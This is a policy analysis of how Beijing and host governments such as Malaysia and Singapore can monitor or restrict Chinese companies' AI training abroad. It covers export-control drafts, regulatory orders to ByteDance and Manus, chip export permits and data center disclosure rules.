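When a training run begins, a developer cannot be sure whether the model will rank in the top ten, because that depends on how good it is and what competitors have released. A model in the top ten could also drop out a few months later. The company could then send it abroad without a licence if it was below the other two limits and the developer had not trained it on important data.

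All three tests apply to a model that leaves China. A company that trains a model from scratch in Malaysia and reaches 10^26 FLOP there crosses the threshold outside China. It does not have to report to MOFCOM under the model entry, as long as the finished model counts as foreign technology or only the group's own staff use it.

### What an automatic licence gives Beijing

An automatic licence seems to give officials information about technology exports but no control over them, since they would not normally delay an export. The ministry has published no form for the licence, but if companies report what they now have to register, officials will learn which technology has left China, who received it, in which country and for what purpose.

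Export controls would give Beijing only patchy knowledge of Chinese companies' AI training abroad. A company reports when restricted technology leaves China, and it can then use that technology for any number of training runs. It may have nothing to report if it trains a new model with open-source software on Nvidia equipment. Officials would learn more from the control-list entry on clusters, because a company that exports Chinese technology for connecting more than 10,000 chips reveals that it is planning a very large data center. Such exports are most likely for centers full of Chinese chips, which depend on Chinese networking.

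The licence would still give Beijing some power over later transfers. Once a technology is on the restricted list, a company needs permission to export it, and the ministry can withdraw the automatic procedure. MOFCOM could announce, for example, that models bound for Malaysia need individual review. Code and weights already in Johor would keep working, but developers revise both constantly, and engineers in China would need permission for each restricted update. A developer with a good research team in Singapore could manage without such updates much longer than one whose engineers are all in Hangzhou.

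Enforcing such a change would be hard, because a company can send weights over a private network without going through customs. For solar technology, MOFCOM's spokesperson said exporters need their licence to deal with banks, tax offices and customs. A parent that copies a model to its own subsidiary may not need to deal with any of them. The automatic licence encourages companies to report, since they lose little by doing so. Refusing licences would weaken that incentive.

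### Supporters and critics

Supporters describe the draft as a narrow rule with clear limits. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, as saying that updating the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, praised the division between banned and restricted models. Yuyuan Tantian argues that numerical thresholds spare companies from guessing what regulators want. The compute and parameter tests do so, but a company whose model ranks ninth on one leaderboard and twelfth on another would still have to guess.

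Foreign commentators worried more about open models. Saillofest asked whether the draft meant the end of China's large open-source models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that AI companies had also warned regulators about tighter controls before the draft appeared. In July, MOFCOM had discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The October draft is milder because it gives open-source releases an automatic licence, and the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations suggest that officials are not trying to stop such releases for now.

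Reuters judged in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, that leaving API access unrestricted could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight. This reading falls between a ban on AI exports and a routine update, and it fits the text of the draft better than either. It applies more to selling AI abroad than to training it there.

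Some Chinese researchers have criticized the catalogue because they think Beijing has controlled too little and too late. They call its management "weak", opaque and slow, and want a structured test, modeled on American practice, for choosing which technologies to restrict, according to a summary reposted by Personal Learnings.

Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted several AI entries since the first version and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. Companies now want clearer guidance on how to apply the rules. For those that train abroad, guidance on rented servers would be the most useful.

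## Party influence and official orders to parent companies

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad has few formal duties toward Beijing. But its founders, most of its engineers and much of its revenue are usually in China, where officials can use them to put pressure on the company. Officials have used this kind of pressure to keep Nvidia chips out of Chinese data centers. In 2026 they made Meta give up a company in Singapore it had already bought. No report so far describes an order about training abroad.

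### Channels into a company

China's Company Law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up organizations inside them, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more party members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private company, it has the narrower formal role of promoting party policy and monitoring whether the company obeys the law. ByteDance and Alibaba both have committees, and a ByteDance vice-president, Zhang Fuping, has served as party secretary. A manager in that position can tell officials what the company is doing and tell colleagues what officials want. It is not publicly known whether either committee has ever discussed a data center abroad.

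In some technology companies, state investors also hold small stakes, often called golden shares because they carry more rights than their size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. In 2023 a firm linked to the CAC took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Both groups train AI models abroad, but these subsidiaries run media services in China. The subsidiaries' directors have no vote on a server lease signed by a Singapore company elsewhere in the group, though they can ask questions and pass on the answers.

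The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. This duty applies to a mainland parent and to Chinese citizens who work for its Singapore subsidiary. The law is mainly a way to obtain information. An intelligence agency could ask an engineer how many chips a cluster has, but the law gives it no clear power to halt a training run for reasons of industrial policy. Nobody has documented such a request at a company that trains abroad, but this is weak evidence that none has been made, because the people involved would have to keep it secret.

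Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an intermediary whose subsidiary ran chips for Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) mentions unproven claims that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the woman for espionage. Even if true, they would not show that the ministry tracks Chinese companies' training runs.

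Regulators can also write to a company or summon its managers. In the summer of 2025, officials sent letters asking companies why they bought Nvidia's H20 instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems in the hardware, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Regulators could send a similar letter asking how many chips a company rents in Johor, and its managers in Hangzhou could answer within a day. Regulators also give instructions this way, and have done so at both ByteDance and Alibaba.

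Companies find it hard to refuse such requests because they need official permission for much of their business in China. For example, a company must pass a security assessment that covers a model's training data before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. A model trained in a Malaysian data center needs the same assessment. The CAC could therefore ask where a model was trained, or reject it, though it is not known to have rejected a model because of where it was trained.

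Ministries can, on national security grounds, stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Travel restrictions would stop engineers from carrying drives to Malaysia, but not from using Malaysian servers remotely from Beijing.

| Channel | What it carries | Evidence at companies that train abroad |
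|---|---|---|
| Party committee | Information and orders | ByteDance and Alibaba have committees, with no known role in training abroad |
| State share with a board seat | Information, and some influence over one subsidiary | ByteDance and Alibaba, in their Chinese media businesses |
| Duty to assist intelligence work | Mainly information | None public |
| Letters and summonses | Information and orders | ByteDance and Alibaba, about Nvidia chips |
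| Domestic licences | Information, and a threat that supports orders | Any company that offers AI to the Chinese public |
| Travel limits | Orders | General reports only; the best-known case is Manus, which built its product on other companies' models |

### The order to ByteDance

In November 2025 The Information reported, citing two ByteDance employees, that Chinese regulators had blocked the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. The ban left ByteDance with chips it could not use. It had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company, partly because it feared that Washington would cut off the supply.

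Regulators had been moving toward such an order for months. In August they asked Chinese companies to halt new orders of Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*. In September the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one model, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several of these companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The Financial Times initially reported that the instruction covered all Nvidia AI chips but later withdrew that claim, according to a correction to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

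In early November, Reuters reported that officials had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. Most data centers in China have received state funding, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). A private company in a northwestern province had already suspended a project that was to use Nvidia chips. Reuters' sources did not name the agency that issued the order and said it was unclear whether it applied nationwide, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

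The ByteDance order probably did not cover data centers abroad. Four months after it became public, reporters learned of the plan to install 36,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance in Malaysia, and a company under a worldwide ban is unlikely to have made such a deal. The order may have pushed more training abroad, because ByteDance still needed computing power but could no longer put its Nvidia chips into new data centers in China.

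### Guidance on the H200

Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Chinese companies ordered more than two million at $27,000 each, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia (2026). Chinese regulators considered tying each company's purchases to the number of Chinese chips it bought, and also considered banning the H200 from sensitive industries such as finance and energy. Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* reports that regulators would have announced any such limits through "window guidance", informal instructions that officials give to companies without publishing a rule.

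In January 2026, Chinese officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips unless necessary. The same week, the customs authorities told agents to keep the chips out of the country, according to Dataconomy's *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions* (2026), which cites Reuters. Officials never defined "necessary", and the only example in The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* is a university research lab. But Beijing also let a few important commercial developers of large models buy limited numbers, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

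By Grunewald's estimate, about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China, or 2 percent of the reported orders. Beijing's guidance explains only part of the gap, because Washington also attached conditions and Nvidia had too few chips to fill the orders. The guidance was still effective despite being vague, probably in large part because chips must pass through customs to reach a Chinese data center. If Beijing discouraged companies from renting H200s in Johor, customs could not stop them, because the chips would not enter China.

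### The July 2026 meetings

In July 2026 officials held meetings on restricting foreign access to Chinese AI models. The export controls they drafted in October, in Announcement 48, were milder than the download limits they had discussed in July, which suggests that objections from AI companies had some effect.

These discussions dealt with foreign access to Chinese companies' models, wherever the models had been trained. A limit on downloads would not stop a company from training a model in Malaysia, although it could affect what the company did with the weights afterward. A developer that wanted to publish its models might then have less reason to train large ones, whether in China or abroad.

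### Has Beijing given orders about training abroad?

No reported order requires a company to stop, reduce or report its training abroad. The news about ByteDance's data centers came out in the same week of November 2025 as the Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training in Southeast Asia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) notes that the authorities were forcing AI companies to use domestic chips at the time. Those companies later rented more capacity abroad.

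Industry figures also talk openly about training abroad. The GDS director who spoke to Asia Times compared Chinese companies' search for chips to water finding its level. He would probably have been more careful if Beijing had forbidden it. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned in November 2026 that new American rules could affect some of its data center plans abroad.

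Officials have given AI companies orders about other foreign dealings. In April 2026 they told promising AI firms to refuse American capital in future funding rounds unless the government approved, according to a Bloomberg report that Lim and Loo cite. Officials could easily issue a similar instruction about foreign computing.

An unreported order could exist, but a general ban on training abroad would be hard to keep secret. Journalists learned of the instructions about the RTX Pro 6000D, the H200 and ByteDance's data centers, and a general ban would involve many more people, including foreign landlords who suddenly lost their largest customers. Officials could more easily keep it secret if they asked a few companies for private reports on their foreign clusters, since only a handful of managers would need to know.

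Beijing most likely accepts training abroad because it is useful. The restrictions at home create demand for Chinese chips, while the leading developers can still train on Nvidia's hardware elsewhere. If so, Beijing could change its attitude once Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough to replace the rented ones.

### Manus moves to Singapore and sells to Meta

Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, shows how far Beijing can reach people and technology that have left the country. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Wuhan and Beijing. In March 2025 it released an AI agent that could browse websites, write code and do research on its own. Manus built the agent on other companies' models and open-source software, according to *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026). Its founder, Xiao Hong, was more interested in the product than in training a large model. In April the company raised $75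 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark.

A few months later, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It kept about 40 of the roughly 120 employees on its Chinese team and laid off most of the others, 宋 reports. On December 29, Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion. The two sides had first made contact only about ten days earlier (高 and 宋, 2026, *Manus第二季，浪子回头*). Xiao was to become a vice-president at Meta, and 100 employees were to join its AI laboratory in Singapore (程, 2026, *Manus宣布恢复独立运营*).

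On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred Manus's founders from leaving China. A foreign ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about it, according to a headline listed in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). 高 and 宋 later described the founders calling their Singapore team from Beijing every day, which is consistent with an exit ban but doesn't prove there was one.

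On April 27, the NDRC issued a one-line statement prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Meta responded that the purchase had fully complied with the law.

### The legal ground

The NDRC gave no reasons, but the office that issued the order handles security reviews of foreign investment. The law firm O'Melveny concludes in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) that officials relied mainly on the 2021 measures governing those reviews. Officials had never before used the measures to undo a completed deal.

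The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a foreign investor must file in advance if it will gain control of a business in an important sector, such as information technology. An investor can have control with less than half the shares if it can strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The three-stage review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. Officials can also review a deal that nobody filed, and can order the parties to restore the situation before it.

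The rules the commerce ministry had named in January were less suitable. Export controls and data rules can restrict what leaves China, but O'Melveny points out that they don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. Officials also considered merger control, according to press reports, but it would have required them to have evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasoning.

Buying a Singapore-based company does not obviously count as foreign investment in China. The order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company, which avoided the question. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, argues that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business. On this view, Manus remained Chinese because its founders came from China and had developed the core technology there. Zhou also thinks officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade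 regulation. The NDRC has not confirmed his account.

Officials could not use the same measures against a Chinese company that trains a model in Johor, because no foreign buyer is involved. The closest equivalent is the security review in the July 2026 investment regulations, but simply leasing servers may not count as an investment.

### What the parties undid

In June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their projects off the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). At the time, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. Instead, a group that included the early investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG bought back the shares for $2 billion, according to market sources cited by Caixin.

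Manus also had to separate its data. In August it deleted some of the data users had created since the day of the sale, after giving them a tool to back up and restore it. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the company then returned to normal operations. Since September 1 it has been independent again, under its three founders.

Meta owned Manus for about five months and could study how it worked. The parties could return shares and delete data, but they could not undo anything Meta had learned in that time. Manus has not disclosed how the two companies divided the intellectual property or who now owns how much of it, according to *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* (晓静, 2026), an article from a Tencent-owned news outlet.

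There is also no sign that the order brought the company back to China. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that in June Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China. By mid-August Manus had not said whether it would, and it still had a team in Singapore.

Singapore's government said the affair had not broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to another Caixin headline. A month later, its deputy prime minister answered a parliamentary question about foreign rules and Singapore companies. *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (Gan, 2026) does not mention Manus, but it states that a foreign state may not enforce its laws in Singapore without Singapore's consent.

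Beijing did not need to act in Singapore because the founders were in China, where officials could speak to them directly. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, since it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers even though China blocks its main services. Neither side has explained why it gave in, so it is hard to tell how much these pressures mattered.

### Founders, staff and technology that have left

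The case suggests that Beijing can reach founders more easily than a company they have moved abroad. Xiao and his two partners had relocated to Singapore, but they were still Chinese citizens and had gone back to China. If they had stayed there in Singapore, Beijing could have issued the same order but would have had much less power to enforce it.

Keeping the founders in Beijing did not interrupt Manus's work. According to 高 and 宋, the company released one or two updates a week during the dispute, about the same rate as at its peak in late 2025. It also finished version 2.0 of its product, which it planned to release once the deal was over. None of its 150 employees left. A developer in the same position could continue a training run in Malaysia remotely, unless officials told the founders to stop it.

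Beijing had less direct power over the staff in Singapore. No report describes an order for them to return, and their work went on much as before. Officials stopped them from becoming Meta employees by cancelling the sale.

The Manus case is weaker evidence of Beijing's reach over technology. Beijing treated the company's software as Chinese after the company had left China, which supports the idea that officials would do the same with a model designed by engineers in China. But the order stopped a foreign buyer from owning the software without preventing Manus from using or improving it abroad.

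Some founders have responded by separating their businesses more clearly. In May 2026 SCMP reported that MiroMind, an AI start-up from the entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, had halted its services in China and moved some staff to Singapore to divide its operations. A company that does this has less to lose in China. But a Singapore-based entrepreneur who works with Chinese AI founders told Lim and Loo that these founders know they must obey Chinese rules on talent and data after they move.

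### Stopping a sale and stopping a training run

Officials had plenty of time to stop the Manus sale. Meta announced the purchase, and 109 days passed between the commerce ministry's statement in January and the order in April. Developers, by contrast, rarely announce a training run before it is over, and the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia could finish about three runs of 10^26 FLOP in 109 days.

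A late order is also less useful against a training run than against a sale. The parties to a sale can return the shares and the money months later, but once a run ends, the company has weights that it can copy in minutes. Beijing could order the company to delete them or forbid it to use them in China, though officials would struggle to confirm that no copy remained abroad.

But if Beijing learned about a training run early enough, stopping it would be much simpler than undoing the Manus sale. The parent could tell its engineers to end the job without needing a foreign buyer's agreement. The company would lose the computing time it had already paid for and would still owe rent on the servers. It might save its latest checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained weights, and continue the run later on chips in China.

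### Does Beijing get whatever it asks for?

One view is that a Chinese company can't refuse a request from the state. The ride-hailing company Didi is a strong example. In 2021 it listed in New York, although regulators had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within days the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Manus is another example, since a one-line order undid a $2 billion sale that had already closed. ByteDance reportedly obeyed as well, even though that meant leaving expensive chips unused.

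The same cases also show companies acting first and dealing with Beijing afterward. Didi went ahead with its listing despite the warning. Manus agreed to a sale in about ten days, without a security review. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, even though officials discouraged such purchases for part of the year. Those officials also wrote to companies to ask why they preferred the H20, which they evidently did not know.

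Officials also don't always give companies a consistent message. The reports on Nvidia chips variously involve the CAC, the customs authorities and unnamed regulators. Beijing told companies in January that they could buy H200s only when necessary, then let a few developers import them. In the Manus case, the commerce ministry announced an inquiry under one set of rules, and an office at the NDRC ended it under another. The agencies may have been looking for the right law more than competing, because Zhou notes that they jointly lead the security reviews.

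Most evidence that companies obey Beijing involves direct orders to a named company, whereas the contrary evidence mostly involves general guidance. If the CAC told ByteDance to end a particular training run in Malaysia, the company would almost certainly comply, because its business in China is worth far more than one model. If officials only asked companies to limit training abroad to what was necessary, many would classify their own training as necessary.

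Requests for information are harder to judge. A company would take a serious risk by lying to a regulator, but it could answer narrowly. If asked how many chips it owns abroad, Alibaba could truthfully leave out those that Speedmatrix operated. To get a complete answer, officials would have to know enough to ask about leases, intermediaries and deposits as well.

Small developers are probably the least likely to receive an order. Officials could easily have stopped the engineers in the suitcase case before they left Beijing, but only if they had known about the training run.

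## Permits and chip rules in host countries

Malaysian officials deal with the land, electricity and imported machines that a data center in Malaysia needs, so they can learn things about a cluster that no Chinese filing contains. They are less likely to know who is using it, because Malaysian law doesn't require data centers to name their customers.

### Approvals for a Malaysian data center

An investor in a Malaysian data center normally starts with the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), which assesses projects and applications for tax breaks. The local council decides on planning permission, and in Johor a state committee has also screened data center proposals since 2024. The operator then signs a supply agreement for a maximum amount of electricity, usually with the national power company, Tenaga Nasional. These approvals deal with the project's cost, site and demand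 for power and water. They don't depend on whether anyone will train AI models there.

Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, and 55 of them were operating, according to Tan. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts their combined maximum demand at about 23.5 gigawatts, more than the Malay Peninsula's peak demand of about 20 gigawatts in 2024. The sector's current capacity is only 1.4 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the approved maximum, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

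One reason for the gap is that many of the centers don't exist yet. Another may be that operators reserve electricity long before they need it. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators do this to lock in the price, and that the profit can exceed the penalty for not using the power. A supply agreement is therefore a poor guide to the size of a cluster, and metered electricity use is a better one.

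### The July 2025 permit

In June 2025, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the engineers with the suitcases, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. According to Fortune, MITI said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions". Less than four weeks later, on July 14, MITI began requiring a permit to move advanced chips out of the country.

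Malaysia's announcement of its AI chip rule is broader than the legal text. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) says that a company needs a permit to export any such chips, transfer them between ships or planes in Malaysia, or move them through the country. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which sets the rule under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, requires 30 days' notice only from an exporter who knows or has reason to suspect that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". A restricted activity is supporting weapons of mass destruction or doing business with people who do. The ministry then decides whether the exporter may apply for a permit.

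The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim concludes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion has nothing to report. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* says it is unclear how closely Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. The ministry repeated the broad version in November 2026, saying companies must get a permit before high-performance American AI chips leave Malaysia (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026).

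A company that relied on the narrow reading to ship servers from Johor to Shenzhen would be taking a risk, because the Act allows fines of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million) for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals. But a court might well follow the directive's wording rather than a press statement. MITI could settle the question by adding the chips to its list of strategic items, which need a permit whatever their suspected use. It said in 2025 that it was considering this.

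The directive uses an American measure, total processing performance (TPP), to determine which chips it covers. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Lower limits apply to chips that fit a lot of computing into a small area. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, falls just outside them.

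The announcement covers only American chips, but both law firms note that the directive isn't limited to them. An applicant must attach a re-export licence from the country of origin, so Washington decides first on Nvidia's chips. Huawei's best chips also exceed the limit, and their country of origin is China. Beijing could therefore have a say in a Malaysian permit for these chips if it ever required a licence to re-export them.

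### Chips that stay in Malaysia

The permit doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them over a network. MITI explains that the Act doesn't control imports, and that exporting means taking an item out of Malaysia or transmitting technology abroad.

The directive lists only equipment, such as chips, computers and their components, so its reference to transmitting technology doesn't cover a trained model, although the model's weights leave Malaysia by network. A developer can send a finished model to China without a permit under this directive, even if it couldn't send the chips used to train it.

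The Act also regulates brokers. MITI's summary defines brokering as arranging the purchase, financing or supply of items, or buying and supplying them, which seems similar to what an intermediary does. But the 2025 directive applies only to export, transhipment and transit. An intermediary that buys chips, installs them in Johor and sells computing time to Alibaba does none of these.

The minister in charge, Johari Abdul Ghani, reached a similar conclusion about Speedmatrix, which ran chips for Alibaba. He said that if the company bought the chips for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

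### Malaysia's response in November 2026

Johari made that remark on November 12, as Washington was preparing new restrictions. The government's position changed within days. On November 10, he had said there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix and no formal request from a foreign authority. On November 13, MITI said it was working with customs to find out whether the company's chips had left Malaysia, and denied that it had ever cleared the company. By November 18, Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

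These inquiries are about whether anyone took chips out of Malaysia illegally. If all of Speedmatrix's machines are still in Johor and working for Alibaba, the inquiries would find no breach of the 2025 directive. On November 18 Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants, and that he wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

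The government also announced three measures that go beyond shipments. None of them had the force of law when ministers announced it.

| Measure | What it asks for | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Export permit, July 2025 | Notice and a permit before advanced chips leave Malaysia | In force, with criminal penalties; the ministry and the directive differ on its scope |
| Data center law, November 12 | Disclosure of operators, sites, power use and imported chips | Under consideration |
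| Statement on American chip rules, November 18 | Compliance with the new American restrictions | A minister's statement, with no Malaysian penalty |
| Notice on blacklisted firms, November 24 | No hosting, leasing or services for seven companies | Advice from MIDA |

The proposed law would give Malaysia some of the information it lacks. Data centers would have to disclose their location, their operators, any hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) involved, their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, Caixin reports. Officials plan to compare electricity use with chip imports to see whether chips have gone missing. They also want operators to pay for electricity they reserve but don't use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

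Tom's Hardware doubts that the comparison would work without physical audits, because the power a chip draws varies. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 300 servers would need about 3 megawatts at full load. Removing 30 servers would lower that maximum by 10 percent, but power use can fall by more than that when engineers pause a training run or customers send fewer requests. A low reading would justify a visit, but wouldn't prove that anyone had moved the chips.

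The reported list of disclosures also omits the final customer and the purpose of the computing. Officials might learn the name of a large Chinese cloud company that ran a center, since it would count as a hyperscaler, but they might not learn the name of an AI developer that rented servers from a Singapore company.

The statement on American rules is weaker than some headlines suggest. Johari said operators "should" comply, but MITI had said five days earlier that Malaysia doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and only expects companies to take them into account. Malaysia would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari wanted Washington to explain, among other things, how the rules treat data centers that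 provide services to third parties, which is what most Chinese customers pay for.

The November 24 notice is also only advice. It followed the American blacklisting of Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and four other companies, and MIDA was to send it to every operator in the country. The government threatened action against anyone who broke the law, but it didn't name a Malaysian law against renting space to a blacklisted company. Operators still have good reasons to follow the advice, because they depend on American chips and bank loans. An investment banker told Teoh that no lender would deal with a company under American investigation.

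In December, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari said the authorities lacked proper records of Nvidia's customers in the country (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). He told parliament that Malaysia needed the records to stop illegal re-exports to China (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Every shipment needs a customs declaration, so Malaysian customs should already have the importers' names. But a declaration made by a freight company or distributor may not show who bought the chips, and no official has to find out unless an import permit is required.

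### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore has gone further in regulating data centers. In October 2026 its parliament passed a bill requiring licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers. The regulator can fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The government had proposed similar licences for cloud services (CNA, 2026, *Proposed licensing regimes to beef up security, sustainability of Singapore's data centres*). The bill mainly covers security, reliability and energy use. A licence gives the regulator a company it can question, but the bill's stated aims don't include tracking who trains models.

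In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to Nvidia chips for China. Prosecutors allege that the men misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that it didn't know their final destination.

In June 2025, US Commerce Department agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers also checked in person how Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was using its chips, and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Singapore later said it had "received limited information or assistance" from the US for its own inquiry. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

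Indonesia and Thailand have done less in public. Indonesia's most useful rule may be a 2020 regulation that requires private online services, including cloud companies, to give officials access to systems or data for supervision and criminal investigations. Officials could try to use it to find out who rents a cluster, though the rule targets websites and apps. Thailand has a 2019 law on trade related to weapons of mass destruction, with a catch-all clause similar to the one behind Malaysia's directive. Neither country is known to require data centers to declare the final user of their chips.

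The best-documented action against companies in these two countries is Washington's blacklisting of Megaspeed's Indonesian and Thai subsidiaries along with the others. The new American licensing rule also covers chips sent to both countries, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

### What a host government knows

Malaysia's power company can measure a data center's hourly electricity use. This gives a rough idea of how many chips are running, and the pattern may also indicate the type of work. A long training run tends to keep the load high day and night, while services for customers are usually busier during the day. The pattern would be hard to interpret at a center that does both.

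Malaysia's investment agency, MIDA, keeps records of the companies that run data centers and of their tenants. When the American blacklist listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, the trade ministry, MITI, used these records to reply that the company, which is Indonesian, was neither an operator nor a tenant of a data center in Malaysia. MITI also knew that Speedmatrix was a tenant that had brought in its own servers and chips. An outbound-investment filing in China would probably reveal neither fact about Speedmatrix, because it belonged to a Singapore company.

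Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, says it makes verification visits as part of its regular monitoring of the sector, but hasn't said what its inspectors check. It says the agencies that enforce the Strategic Trade Act include the police, customs and the communications regulator. An inspector with access to the server rooms could count the machines and record the chips' serial numbers, which Nvidia could match to its sales. Malaysia doesn't collect serial numbers through an import permit, so it would have to request them or inspect the chips.

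The records usually identify only the tenant. Teoh reports that Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users. Nvidia, however, requires its cloud partners to give it some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. YTL, the conglomerate whose Johor data center housed Speedmatrix's chips, is one of these partners. It is unclear whether a tenant with its own chips counts toward the limit. No Malaysian rule requires anyone to report which model a customer is training or how many operations the training takes.

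### Could Beijing get this information?

No published agreement gives Chinese ministries access to Malaysian or Singaporean data center records. China exchanges tax information with both countries, but that information covers income and bank accounts. Malaysia and China also have a treaty on assistance in criminal cases. It would do little to help enforce China's investment rules, because failing to file under those rules is an administrative matter in China and not a crime in Malaysia.

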